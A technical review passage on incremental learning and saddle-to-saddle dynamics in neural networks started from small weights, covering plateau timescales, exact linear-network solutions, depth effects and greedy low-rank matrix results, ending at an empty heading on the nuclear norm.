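# Incremental learning and saddle-to-saddle dynamics in neural networks trained from small initial weights

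## Small initial weights, plateaus and saddles: the background

Incremental learning is a pattern in neural network training in which the function the network computes becomes more complex in separate steps. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training changes them little by little to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of examples. When the weights start very close to zero, the loss often falls in steps. It hardly changes for a long stretch (a plateau), drops quickly, and levels off again at a lower value.

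In a small example from *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) trained a network of six neurons on 64 examples whose input vectors were all at right angles to one another. Each time the loss dropped, the network fitted another group of examples, and one more neuron, whose weights had stayed near zero until then, grew to full size. A neuron is dormant while its weights are near zero and active once it has grown enough to affect the output.

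In this report, "incremental learning" means that the network's function changes in steps while the task and data stay the same. The older and more common use of the phrase is for training a model on a stream of new tasks.

### The network and its training

Most of the theory concerns a network with two layers of weights. For an input vector x it computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x).

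Each of the m terms is one neuron. It takes the inner product of x with its input weights wᵢ, passes the result through a fixed function σ, the activation, and multiplies by its output weight aᵢ. A common activation is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. If σ(z) = z, the network is linear. The squared loss on n examples (xₖ, yₖ) is

L = (1/2n) Σₖ (f(xₖ) − yₖ)².

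Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short distance in the direction in which L falls fastest, and the learning rate sets the length of each step. As the learning rate goes to zero, the steps approach a smooth path that solves dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ is the vector of all the weights. This is called gradient flow, and most theorems on staged learning are about it.

The initialisation scale α, which multiplies the random starting weights, strongly affects how much the features (the responses σ(wᵢ·x) of the hidden neurons) change during training. With large starting weights, a tiny relative change in each is enough to fit the data, so the features hardly move and the network behaves like a linear model built on fixed features. This is called the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the starting weights are small and the neurons have to turn and grow a long way before the output is useful,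 so the features change substantially. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, found a sharp version of this contrast in very wide linear networks. The starting point lies very close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle if the variance of the starting weights shrinks more slowly than one over the width, but close to a saddle and far from any solution if the variance shrinks faster.

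### Why the origin is a saddle

A saddle is a point where the gradient of the loss is zero but from which some direction still lowers the loss. The origin, where every weight is zero, is such a point whenever σ(0) = 0, which holds for the linear, ReLU, square and tanh activations. The reason is that a neuron's two sets of weights multiply each other. Write rₖ = yₖ − f(xₖ) for the residual, the part of the target that the network has not yet fitted. The gradients for neuron i are

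∂L/∂aᵢ = −(1/n) Σₖ rₖ σ(wᵢ·xₖ),

∂L/∂wᵢ = −(1/n) Σₖ rₖ aᵢ σ′(wᵢ·xₖ) xₖ.

The first expression is zero when wᵢ is zero, because σ(0) = 0, and the second is zero when aᵢ is zero, because it contains aᵢ as a factor. Changing only one set of weights from zero therefore leaves the loss unchanged, while changing both by small amounts changes it by about −aᵢ times the average of rₖσ(wᵢ·xₖ). If that average is nonzero for some wᵢ, an output weight of the same sign lowers the loss and one of the opposite sign raises it. This argument requires σ(0) = 0. The logistic activation equals ½ at zero, so with it the gradient with respect to the output weights is generally nonzero even at the origin.

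The same argument works when some neurons are already active. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, divide the neurons into a dormant set, with all weights at zero, and an active set. If the gradient with respect to the active neurons' weights is zero, the whole network is at a critical point (a point of zero gradient). Six neurons allow 2⁶ = 64 such divisions. The loss surface can therefore have many critical points where only some neurons are active, and training plausibly passes near several of them. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics refers to training that does this, slowing down near each saddle and then moving quickly to the next.

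### How long the wait lasts

Gradient flow started exactly at the origin would stay there for ever. Started a little way off, it leaves, but slowly. Take a single linear neuron with one input weight w and one output weight a, and let the loss be ½(2 − aw)², so that the product aw has to reach 2. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = (2 − aw)w and dw/dt = (2 − aw)a.

It follows that a² − w² is constant, so if the two weights start equal, they stay equal. This is the simplest case of balanced initialisation, in which the norms of the weights match across layers. Gradient flow preserves this balance in linear and ReLU networks. With a = w, the two equations reduce to dw/dt = (2 − w²)w, which is approximately dw/dt = 2w while w is small.

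A weight that starts at α and obeys dw/dt = 2w grows as w(t) = αe²ᵗ, so it reaches size 1 at time ½ ln(1/α). This takes 2.30 units of time from a start of 0.01 and 4.61 from a start of 0.0001. Making the start a hundred times smaller doubles the total time here, but growing from 0.1 to 1 takes 1.15 units in both cases.

| Starting weight α | log(1/α) | Time to reach 1 | Time from 0.1 to 1 | Time to reach 1, divided by log(1/α) | Time from 0.1 to 1, divided by log(1/α) |
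|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 4.61 | 1.15 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.00000001 | 18.42 | 9.21 | 1.15 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The solution to the full equation is an S-shaped curve, which slows down near the end, but the conclusion still holds. Smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau but don't change how long the drop takes. The loss falls from 90% to 10% of its starting value in about 0.92 units of time, whether the weights start at 0.01 or 0.0001.

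This makes the limit α → 0 hard to study. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, point out that at any fixed time the weights tend to zero with α, so in the limit they never leave zero. They therefore accelerate time, measuring it in units of log(1/α). In the last two columns of the table, the neuron always reaches size 1 at accelerated time 0.5, but the climb takes up less and less of the scale as α shrinks, and in the limit it becomes an instantaneous jump.

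A second, independent neuron whose product has to reach 1 instead of 2 grows at half the rate and reaches size 1 at accelerated time 1. The total loss of the two neurons starts at ½·2² + ½·1² = 2.5, stays there until accelerated time 0.5, drops to 0.5, stays there until time 1, and drops to zero. A piecewise constant path like this is a jump process. The middle step is a saddle, where the first neuron has finished, the second is still at zero, and the loss can fall further only if both weights of the second neuron move. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the same behavior for whole weight matrices. There, the limiting path stays at one critical point until accelerated time crosses a threshold, and each threshold is inversely proportional to the strength of the component that the network learns next.

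Neurons in real networks have many input weights, so each has a direction as well as a size. While neurons are dormant, they contribute almost nothing to the output, so the residual stays nearly constant and they do not influence one another. Kunin and colleagues separate a dormant neuron's motion into turning and growing. For the usual activations with a nonzero slope at the origin, the neuron turns at a speed that does not depend on its size, but grows at a rate proportional to its size. The turning phase, called early alignment, therefore ends early in the plateau, and growth takes up the remaining time, about log(1/α). The plateau ends when the first dormant neuron reaches a size of about 1. The residual then changes, so the remaining dormant neurons have a new target.

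When two layers start small, the length of the first plateau grows logarithmically with the inverse of the initial scale. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) show in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that with three or more small layers it grows as a power of the inverse scale, so the plateau lasts far longer.

### Plateaus in earlier research

Plateaus were a known problem in the 1990s, including in networks whose weights did not start near zero. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla applied methods from statistical physics to a "student" network that learns from examples labelled by a fixed "teacher" network of the same design. They fixed every output weight at one and used each example for only one update. When the number of inputs is very large, the error depends only on the overlaps (inner products) between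 the neurons' weight vectors, and these overlaps obey a closed set of differential equations.

Saad and Solla solved the equations for three student neurons and three teacher neurons. The student soon reached a state in which all three of its neurons resembled every teacher neuron equally, and the error stopped falling. For small learning rates, the theory predicts an error of 0.0203 on this plateau. The state is an unstable fixed point away from the origin, where each student neuron has a squared length of 0.2. The differences between neurons do start out tiny, since the initial overlaps with the teacher lay between 0 and 10⁻¹². Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, describe the escape as the exponential growth of these small asymmetries, which follows the same arithmetic as the growth in size in the scalar example. When the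 three teacher neurons were equally important, the student's neurons specialised together. When they differed in importance, the student left the symmetric state in a sequence of escapes, ordered by relevance. This work therefore already showed staged learning that did not need small weights.

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, a preprint of work published in 2000, studied the shape of the loss surface rather than the training trajectory. They proved that every critical point of a network with H − 1 hidden neurons gives rise to lines of critical points in a network with H. One way to build such a line is to copy a neuron and split its output weight between the two copies in any proportion. The points on that line may all be saddles, or the line may contain a segment of local minima with saddles beyond its ends. Another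 way is to add a neuron whose input and output weights are zero and whose bias can take any value. The points on this second kind of line are always saddles.

Fukumizu and Amari explained plateaus using the copied neurons. Updates on single examples make the weights wander at random along the segment of local minima until they reach a part of the line that consists of saddles. In one simulation the error stayed flat for about 50,000 passes through the data before it fell. Fukumizu and Amari left open whether the saddles in their theorems are the only cause of plateaus. The idle neuron is the more relevant construction for training from small weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the nesting to convolutional and attention-based networks, and finds that the saddles visited in training are not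 of the general copied-neuron type.

### Three claims that call for different evidence

Much of the literature uses three claims interchangeably, although none implies the next: networks learn simple functions before complex ones, they learn in discrete stages, and these stages are periods spent near saddles.

Learning simple functions first is one form of simplicity bias, and it has the broadest support. Town and colleagues trace it to experiments that Arpit and colleagues published in 2017 and Nakkiran and colleagues in 2019, and others have since reported it across many architectures and tasks. But a network can learn some things before others without its loss falling in steps. Suppose that two components of the error shrink as e⁻²ᵗ and e⁻ᵗ, as they can in a lazy network. At time 1, about 14 per cent of the first and 37 per cent of the second remain, so the network has learned more of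 the first, yet the loss has fallen smoothly. Zhang and colleagues note that the architectures that produce staircases can also train smoothly from a different initialisation. They measure simplicity by effective width, the smallest number of neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads that could express the function the network currently computes, which needn't agree with other measures of simplicity.

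Discrete stages are visible in loss curves, and *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) cites experiments in which deep networks show several plateaus, on both supervised and self-supervised tasks. But a loss curve is an aggregate, so a sudden drop doesn't show that one unit switched on. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a counterexample in transformers, the networks behind current language models. In controlled settings, many attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) gradually acquired the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Their contributions largely added up, and the sharp transition came from the sum. Even real stages don't prove that the initial weights were small. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) proves that incremental learning persists under standard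 initialisation for targets that depend on only a few directions in the input.

A flat stretch of loss is not enough to establish that the stages are visits to saddles, since wandering among local minima, as in Fukumizu and Amari's simulation, looks the same on the loss curve. Establishing it takes either a proof or evidence that the gradient nearly vanishes on the plateau and that some direction from there lowers the loss. Pesme and Flammarion have a proof covering the whole of training for diagonal linear networks, a simplified model in which each input has its own pair of weights, and Town and colleagues have one for ReLU networks on orthogonal data. In Pesme and Flammarion's theorem, a weight that has become active can switch off again at a later jump, so even here saddles are less tightly tied to growing complexity than the name "incremental learning" suggests. For two-layer networks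 in general, Kunin and colleagues still call the small-α limit a conjecture, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists the full course of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. In realistic transformers, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the link between the specialisation of attention heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is not yet fully established.

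## Exact solutions for linear networks

For a network with linear activations, one can write the whole course of training as a formula and see the stages in it. Such a network multiplies its input by a product of weight matrices, so it can compute only what a single matrix can. But because the layers multiply each other, the loss is still non-convex in the weights, and training from small initial weights still produces plateaus and drops in the loss. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* traces the closed-form solution for two layers back to a 1998 paper by Fukumizu. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) splits training into a separate scalar equation for each mode, and later work mostly builds on this version.

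### One equation for each mode

Take two weight matrices, f(x) = W₂W₁x, and whitened inputs, meaning inputs whose components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The data then affect training only through the input-output correlation matrix C = (1/n) Σₖ yₖxₖᵀ. Up to a constant, the squared loss is ½‖W₂W₁ − C‖², and gradient flow gives

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁) and dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

The singular value decomposition writes C as a sum λ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the input patterns vᵢ are orthogonal to one another, and so are the output patterns uᵢ. Each term is a mode, and its strength λᵢ measures the association between vᵢ and uᵢ.

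From an arbitrary start the modes interact. Let aᵢ be the vector of weights that carries input pattern vᵢ into the hidden layer, and bᵢ the vector that carries the hidden layer to output pattern uᵢ. Saxe and colleagues found two kinds of terms in the equations. Within a mode, aᵢ and bᵢ make each other grow and turn towards each other. Between modes, the vectors push each other apart until they are at right angles. The authors removed this competition by choosing an aligned start, in which aᵢ and bᵢ point in the same hidden direction and different modes use perpendicular directions. Gradient flow preserves this arrangement, so only the lengths of the vectors change. Writing a and b for the two lengths in one mode of strength λ,

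da/dt = b(λ − ab) and db/dt = a(λ − ab).

This is the single linear neuron of the previous section, with λ in place of 2. The product θ = ab is the strength that the network has so far given to the mode, and it obeys dθ/dt = (a² + b²)(λ − θ). If the start is also balanced, then a = b at all times and dθ/dt = 2θ(λ − θ). Running the clock twice as fast removes the 2:

dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. Separating the variables shows that ln(θ/(λ − θ)) rises at the constant rate λ, and solving for θ gives

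θ(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1)e^(−λt)),

where θ₀ is the starting value. This S-shaped curve reaches half its final height at time ln(λ/θ₀ − 1)/λ.

### Two modes from two starting sizes

Suppose C has two modes, with strengths 4 and 1. The table shows how they evolve from a very small initialization and from a moderate one, with time measured on the faster clock.

| Starting value θ₀ | Strong mode at half height | Weak mode at half height | Strong mode climbs from 10% to 90% | Weak mode climbs from 10% to 90% | Weak mode when the strong one is at 90% |
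|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 3.80 | 13.82 | 3.25 to 4.35 | 11.62 to 16.01 | 0.008% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 2.20 | 0.37 to 1.47 | 0 to 4.39 | 32% |

The strong mode rises first in both rows, but the loss falls in distinct stages only from the small start. There it falls from 8.5 to 0.5 around time 3.8, stays at 0.5 for about seven units, and then falls to zero. From a start of 0.1, the two modes' rises overlap and the loss has no second plateau. As with the single neuron, the smaller start lengthens only the waits before the rises. It lengthens the weak mode's wait more, because a mode's wait is roughly ln(1/θ₀)/λ. In accelerated time, the two half-height times of the first row become 0.28 and 1.00, close to their limits of 1/4 and 1.

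The plateau at 0.5 occurs when training passes close to a saddle. At each critical point of this network, some modes are at full strength and the rest are at zero. Citing earlier work, Saxe and colleagues note that every critical point is unstable except the one with the strongest modes, as many as the hidden layer can represent. With two modes and enough hidden neurons to learn both, the network has three saddles, where it has learned nothing, only the strong mode, or only the weak mode. Training from small, aligned initial weights passes close to the first two but never near the third.

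Saxe and colleagues also tested the formula where its assumptions fail. Their training set paired 32 orthogonal inputs with vectors of 1,000 features, generated from a five-level binary tree so that the data had modes of many strengths. They compared the formula with simulations of a linear network that started from small random weights and a network with tanh activations. The formula reasonably approximated both simulations for the seven modes they plotted. The simulated modes rose at somewhat different times than predicted, and they attributed the delays to competition between modes and to the saturation of tanh. They also warned that the good match for tanh probably depends on the task.

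### Depth makes the steps sharper

The argument extends to L weight matrices if they are aligned and balanced across all layers. Each mode is then a product of L equal numbers, and each factor contributes equally to its growth. On the original clock, as Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, write it,

dθ/dt = Lθ^(2−2/L)(λ − θ).

Setting L = 2 gives dθ/dt = 2θ(λ − θ). Setting L = 1, which corresponds to a network with a single weight matrix, gives dθ/dt = λ − θ. Every mode that starts near zero then reaches half its final value at about time ln 2 = 0.69, regardless of its strength. Learning in stages therefore requires weights that multiply each other as well as a small initialization.

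For L ≥ 3 the growth of a small mode is slower than exponential at first and faster later. Its growth rate relative to its own size is about Lλθ^(1−2/L), which is constant for two layers but proportional to the cube root of θ for three. A tiny mode in a three-layer network hardly moves, and the more it grows, the faster it grows. Solving the equation for the two modes above, with θ₀ = 0.000001 and the original clock, gives these times:

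| Layers | Strong mode at half height | Its climb from 10% to 90% takes | Weak mode at half height | Its climb from 10% to 90% takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.55 | 6.91 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 24.9 | 0.32 | 99.1 | 2.01 |

With two layers, each climb lasts about 30 per cent as long as the time to reach half height. With three layers this falls to between 1 and 2 per cent, so the loss curve looks much more like a staircase. Depth makes less difference from the moderate start of 0.1. When the strong mode is at 90 per cent, the weak one is at 20 per cent with three layers and 32 per cent with two.

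If each individual weight starts at α, a mode is learned only after a long delay of about α^(−(L−2))/((L − 2)λ), which for three layers and α = 0.01 is 100/λ. This is the linear version of the power law that Rawal and DeWeese found for nonlinear networks. Saxe and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid such delays. They trained linear networks with between 2 and 99 weight matrices on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and tuned the learning rate separately for each depth. When the weights started out aligned, with θ₀ = 0.001, the number of steps needed levelled off as depth grew. The theory predicts this, and also predicts that the extra delay due to depth is inversely proportional to θ₀. They therefore advised starting every mode at a strength near 1, for instance with random orthogonal weight matrices. Deep networks started this way train fast, but they are outside the regime in which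 the staircase appears.

### How small the start must be

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) defines incremental learning for finite θ₀, because a result about the limit θ₀ → 0 doesn't establish whether a given network will learn in stages. A network learns two modes incrementally if at some moment the stronger mode has reached at least a fraction f of its final value while the weaker one has reached at most a fraction s of its own, where f is between ¾ and 1 and s is between 0 and ¼. The paper then bounds the largest θ₀ for which such a moment exists. Its model divides the loss by the square of the depth, which removes the factor L from the mode equation but leaves the order of learning unchanged.

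The answer depends on the ratio r = λ₁/λ₂ of the two strengths. For two layers, the threshold is at most

sλ₂(s/(rf))^((1−s)/(r−1)).

The threshold becomes exponentially small as the two modes approach equal strength, because r − 1 is in the denominator of the exponent. For three or more layers, it shrinks only as a power of r − 1, (r − 1)^(L/(L−2)), which is the cube for three layers and the square for four. Solving the mode equations with s = 0.1 and f = 0.9 shows how large the difference is.

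| Strengths of the two modes | Largest θ₀, two layers | Largest θ₀, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| 1.1 and 1 | 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.00009 |

The bottom row corresponds to individual starting weights of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ with two layers and 0.045 with three. Gissin and colleagues concluded that staged learning is possible in shallow models but hard to observe in practice, and that depth makes it observable from realistic starting weights. The top row qualifies the claim about shallow models, because two-layer networks can separate modes of clearly different strength from quite ordinary starting weights. The difficulty arises when modes are nearly equal in strength.

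### Gradient descent with finite steps

These results assume gradient flow, but real training takes finite steps. The usual argument that small steps stay close to the flow holds only over a fixed time interval, and here the time needed to learn each mode grows without bound as the initial weights shrink. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by bounding the discrete steps directly for two-layer networks. If the weights start at e^(−δ) and the learning rate is η, the network learns mode i after about δ/(ηλᵢ) steps, and in the limit of large δ it learns the modes strictly one after another.

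Their conditions on η don't depend on how long training lasts. The learning rate must be below 1/(2λ₁) and small compared with the relative gaps between neighbouring modes. For strengths 4 and 1, any η below 0.125 is small enough. For strengths 4 and 3.9, the bound drops to about 0.0033. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, so learning may still happen in stages with a larger step. Gissin and colleagues have a similar result for finite starts, but only for depth two, where gradient descent again needs an exponentially small θ₀.

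Gidel and colleagues also replaced whitening with a weaker assumption, that the input correlation matrix and C share their input-side singular directions. The delay before a mode grows still depends on λᵢ, but the mode levels off at λᵢ divided by the variance of the inputs in that direction. A linear autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input, satisfies the assumption exactly. All its modes end at 1, and it learns them in order of decreasing variance. Between the k-th jump and the next, the limiting network is the smallest-norm solution of the regression problem restricted to matrices of rank at most k. In a simulation on 20-dimensional data built from five underlying directions, the two-layer autoencoder's total mode strength rose almost as a step function, while a single matrix trained on the same data showed no such steps.

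Real data satisfy the weaker assumption only roughly. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gidel and colleagues measured violations of 0.028 for MNIST, and 0.030 and 0.17 for the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The corresponding violations of whitening were all about 0.7. They describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, though their figures give a factor of between 4 and 25. These measurements make the assumption look reasonable, but the violations are still far too large for the theorems to apply. With weights that start at e^(−δ), the step-function theorem for gradient flow allows a nonzero violation only if it shrinks as e^(−δ² ln δ). For δ = 10, the weights start at about 0.00005 and the bound is around 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The result for finite steps requires the violation to be exactly zero.

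### Random starts and many modes

An aligned start is a strong assumption because it requires knowing the singular directions of C before training. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* removes this assumption for whitened inputs. One layer starts at zero and the other at a small multiple of a random matrix with orthonormal columns, which has no special relation to the data. The closed-form solution still applies, and it shows that training aligns the weights with the singular directions.

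While the weights are small, the term W₂W₁ in the gradient is negligible next to C, so the equations are approximately linear. Each mode's component in the product of the weights then grows roughly as e^(2λt). The product remains close to zero, but its stronger modes quickly dominate the weaker ones, and its leading singular directions turn towards those of C. The squared distance between the k leading directions and their targets shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(λₖ−λₖ₊₁)t), which for strengths 4 and 1 is a factor of about 400 per unit of time. Like the early alignment of single neurons, this alignment happens well before the first drop in the loss if α is small enough, and it isn't visible in the loss curve.

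In finite dimension, the network then learns the modes in the same steps as it does from an aligned start. At accelerated time s, it has learned exactly the modes with strength greater than 1/s, up to the number its hidden layer can represent.

When the input, hidden and output dimensions all grow in proportion, and the number of modes in C grows with them, the separate drops in the loss merge into one smooth decline. Whitening still requires at least as many examples as inputs. The modes now fill a continuous range of strengths, and each accounts for a vanishing share of the loss. At accelerated time s, the network has learned every mode stronger than 1/s, and every weaker mode is still at zero. Suppose that the strengths are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The loss then has only its first plateau, which lasts until accelerated time ½. It falls to 34 per cent of its starting value by time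 ⅔ and reaches zero at time 1. A network that learns its modes one after another can therefore have a smooth loss curve.

Modes of nearly equal strength also slow the alignment. If the hidden layer is too narrow to hold every mode, training has to separate the weakest mode the network keeps from others close to it in strength, and the squared error in the learned directions falls only as 1/t.

This smooth limit comes from letting the dimension grow first and shrinking α afterwards. At any fixed dimension with distinct strengths, a small enough α brings the staircase back, but judging by the thresholds of Gissin and colleagues, α may have to be very small. Even the simulations of the smooth decline, with 500 inputs, used starting weights on the order of 10⁻²⁰ to get close to the limit. For a real two-layer network with many similar modes, a blurred staircase is probably more realistic.

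### Limits of the linear theory

The most obvious restriction is that the network can only compute a linear function. The matrix C fixes in advance which modes exist and in what order the network learns them, whereas in a nonlinear network each newly active neuron can change the order for the rest. Gissin and colleagues found one nonlinear network with exactly the same equation. Its neurons square their inputs, its output is the sum of their activations, and training minimises the variance of the error rather than its mean square. The eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix, follow dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ). But this works because the output is linear in WᵀW, so the example is weak evidence about ReLU networks.

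The order of learning also depends on the training method. Jacobs and Burkholz show that the modes grow in parallel under full-batch Muon, a recent optimiser.

Exact solutions still have to assume alignment, except in two-layer networks with whitened inputs. When the inputs are correlated along directions that differ from those of C, no single matrix determines the path, and the order of learning may depend on the path itself. In earlier simulations of deeper networks with a single output, alignment still came before growth, but no longer on a clearly separate timescale. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* lists a rigorous account of this as an open problem. Without alignment the modes don't decouple, so proofs for general starting weights have to track the rank of whole matrices instead of solving one equation per mode.

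## Theorems on matrices whose rank grows step by step

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so a linear network that has learned k modes computes a matrix of rank k. Rank is still a sensible measure of progress when the weights start in random directions and the modes interact.

The easiest such case is training on the whole target matrix. Gissin and colleagues had reduced this case to the scalar mode equation, but only for an aligned initialisation. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) drops the alignment assumption for a symmetric factorisation, where a product UUᵀ is trained to match the target. A closed-form solution still exists, and the paper proves that, for each k, UUᵀ stays close to the target's best rank-k approximation during some time interval. The target's singular values still determine the order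 in which the modes are learned.

Training is harder to analyze when the data give only partial information about the target matrix W\*. In matrix sensing, the learner has m numbers yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, W\*⟩, each the inner product of the unknown W\* with a known measurement matrix Aᵢ. Matrix completion is the special case in which each measurement reveals one entry of W\*. With few measurements, infinitely many matrices fit the data exactly, and which one training finds depends on its implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach certain solutions among many that fit equally well. The gradient depends on which entries or combinations of entries the data cover, so the singular directions of W\* no longer determine the path of training.

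### Starting variance and distance to a saddle

Jacot and colleagues studied linear networks with L weight matrices and hidden layers of width w. The loss can be any differentiable convex function of the product matrix, provided the zero matrix does not minimise it. The random starting weights have variance w^(−γ), where γ is at least 1 − 1/L. As the width grows, the distances from the starting point scale as follows, up to constant factors.

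| Exponent | Distance to the nearest perfect solution | Distance to the nearest saddle |
|---|---|---|
| γ < 1 | w^(−(1−γ)(L−1)/2) | w^((1−γ)/2) |
| γ = 1 | constant | constant |
| γ > 1 | constant | w^(−(γ−1)/2) |

For four weight matrices and a width w of 10,000, γ = 3/4 puts the initial weights about 0.03 from the nearest global minimum and 3.2 from the nearest saddle, while γ = 2 gives distances of about 1 and 0.01. If the first and last weight matrices are zero, every gradient vanishes whatever the matrices between them contain, so the nearby saddle needn't be the origin. The first and last matrices each have on the order of w entries with variance w^(−γ), so setting them to zero means moving a distance of about √(w · w^(−γ)).

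When γ < 1, very wide networks behave as if gradient descent adjusted the product matrix directly, with no bias towards low rank. Jacot and colleagues tested this by completing a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20 per cent of its entries. For γ < 1, the solutions had almost full rank, and their test error was about the same as that of guessing zero everywhere, or worse. For γ > 1, the test error approached zero. As width grows, the plateaus disappear for γ < 1, keep roughly the same length at γ = 1, and get longer for γ > 1, so reaching a low-rank solution takes more training time.

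### The first path and the conjecture about the rest

To study the small-weight regime, Jacot and colleagues fixed the width and let α go to zero, measuring time from the moment when the weights reach a small fixed size. They proved that the training path then converges to the path of a network with a single neuron in each hidden layer, embedded in the wide network and rotated. The limiting path leads from the origin to a critical point at which every weight matrix has rank one.

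The theorem requires the gradient of the loss at the zero matrix to have a unique largest singular value, but it doesn't require the initial weights to be balanced. It holds with probability 1 over the random initial weights for networks with up to three weight matrices, and with probability at least ½ for deeper ones. The guarantee is weaker for deeper networks because the proof doesn't rule out that they get stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

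Jacot and colleagues only conjecture what happens after the first rank-one critical point. They expect gradient flow to continue through a sequence of saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a global minimum or diverges. These saddles would be local minima for networks of width 1, 2, 3 and so on. In a simulation with four weight matrices of width 100, the loss for completing a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three showed three plateaus, as expected under the conjecture.

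Two obstacles prevent the same proof from working at the next saddle. First, a random start almost surely has some component along the best escape direction from the origin, but the path to the second saddle is nearly deterministic and might arrive with almost no component along the best escape direction there. Adding a little random noise near each saddle would solve this, but it would also change the training method. The second obstacle arises only with three or more weight matrices. At the origin, the first L − 1 derivatives of the loss all vanish, whereas at the rank-one saddle the loss curves upwards in some directions and is flat to high order in others, which complicates the analysis.

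### Greedy low-rank learning

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, described the conjectured path as an algorithm. They minimise a convex function f(W) over matrices of the form W = UUᵀ, where U is square and so places no limit on the rank. (A product UVᵀ reduces to this case if one stacks U and V into one matrix.) Greedy low-rank learning then works as follows:

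1. Start from W = 0.
2. Compute −∇f(W) and find its largest eigenvalue μ₁ with eigenvector u₁. If μ₁ is not positive, W is optimal and the algorithm stops.
3. Add the column √ε·u₁ to U, where ε is tiny. This raises the rank by one.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns of U until it converges to a new critical point, then go back to step 2.

Gradient flow behaves very similarly, although this behavior is not built into it. Suppose W has settled near a critical point and δ is a column of U that is still almost zero. It obeys dδ/dt = −∇f(W)δ, and since W hardly moves, the component of δ along an eigenvector of −∇f(W) with eigenvalue μ grows as e^(μt). The component along u₁ grows fastest and becomes much larger than the others, as in the early alignment of two-layer linear networks. This is a continuous version of power iteration, a standard way to compute a leading eigenvector.

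For the first phase, Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow follows the greedy path as the initialisation shrinks. They assume that μ₁ at the origin is positive and strictly larger than the second eigenvalue μ₂, and that the initialisation keeps a non-negligible component along u₁. If the rank-one matrix at the end of this phase minimises f, then under mild further conditions gradient flow converges to it. Otherwise gradient flow almost surely continues past it, because every critical point that isn't a global minimum is a saddle with a direction of strictly negative curvature, and gradient flow from a random initialisation converges to such a saddle with probability zero.

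For later phases, the theorem assumes that gradient flow comes arbitrarily close to the next critical point as α shrinks, with a non-negligible component along the new u₁. Under this assumption, the flow leaves that point along the greedy path. Li and colleagues expect the assumption to hold for generic problems but don't prove it. Jacot and colleagues found the same gap.

Experiments by Li and colleagues support the expectation. They generated a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three and revealed about 30 per cent of its entries. They ran gradient descent from 20 random starts at each scale of the initial weights. It came closer to the greedy path as the scale shrank, and it passed near the same critical points of rank 0, 1, 2 and 3. In a second test with about 25 per cent of the entries, greedy low-rank learning recovered the matrix completely, while an older greedy method, Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit,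 had difficulty. The older method adds the same kind of direction in each round but then adjusts only the coefficients of the fixed rank-one pieces, so it can't correct an early direction that the missing entries have distorted.

Partial observation also makes the stages harder to separate. If W starts at size α, the second-strongest direction has grown to about α^(1−μ₂/μ₁) when the strongest reaches size 1. The two largest eigenvalues of the hidden matrix were 17.41 and 8.85, so with full observation, starting about 100 times smaller would make the second component ten times smaller. In the experiment, the two largest eigenvalues of −∇f(0) were 6.23 and 5.41, so the same reduction requires starting about 40 million times smaller.

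Depth helps here. For three or more layers started at α times the identity matrix, Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow comes within a distance proportional to α of the rank-one solution, provided that one exists and some regularity conditions hold. They only conjecture a similar advantage in later phases, but in their matrix completion experiments, deeper models found low-rank solutions from starting scales of about 0.001. Using more than three layers brought little further benefit.

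### The dispute over the nuclear norm

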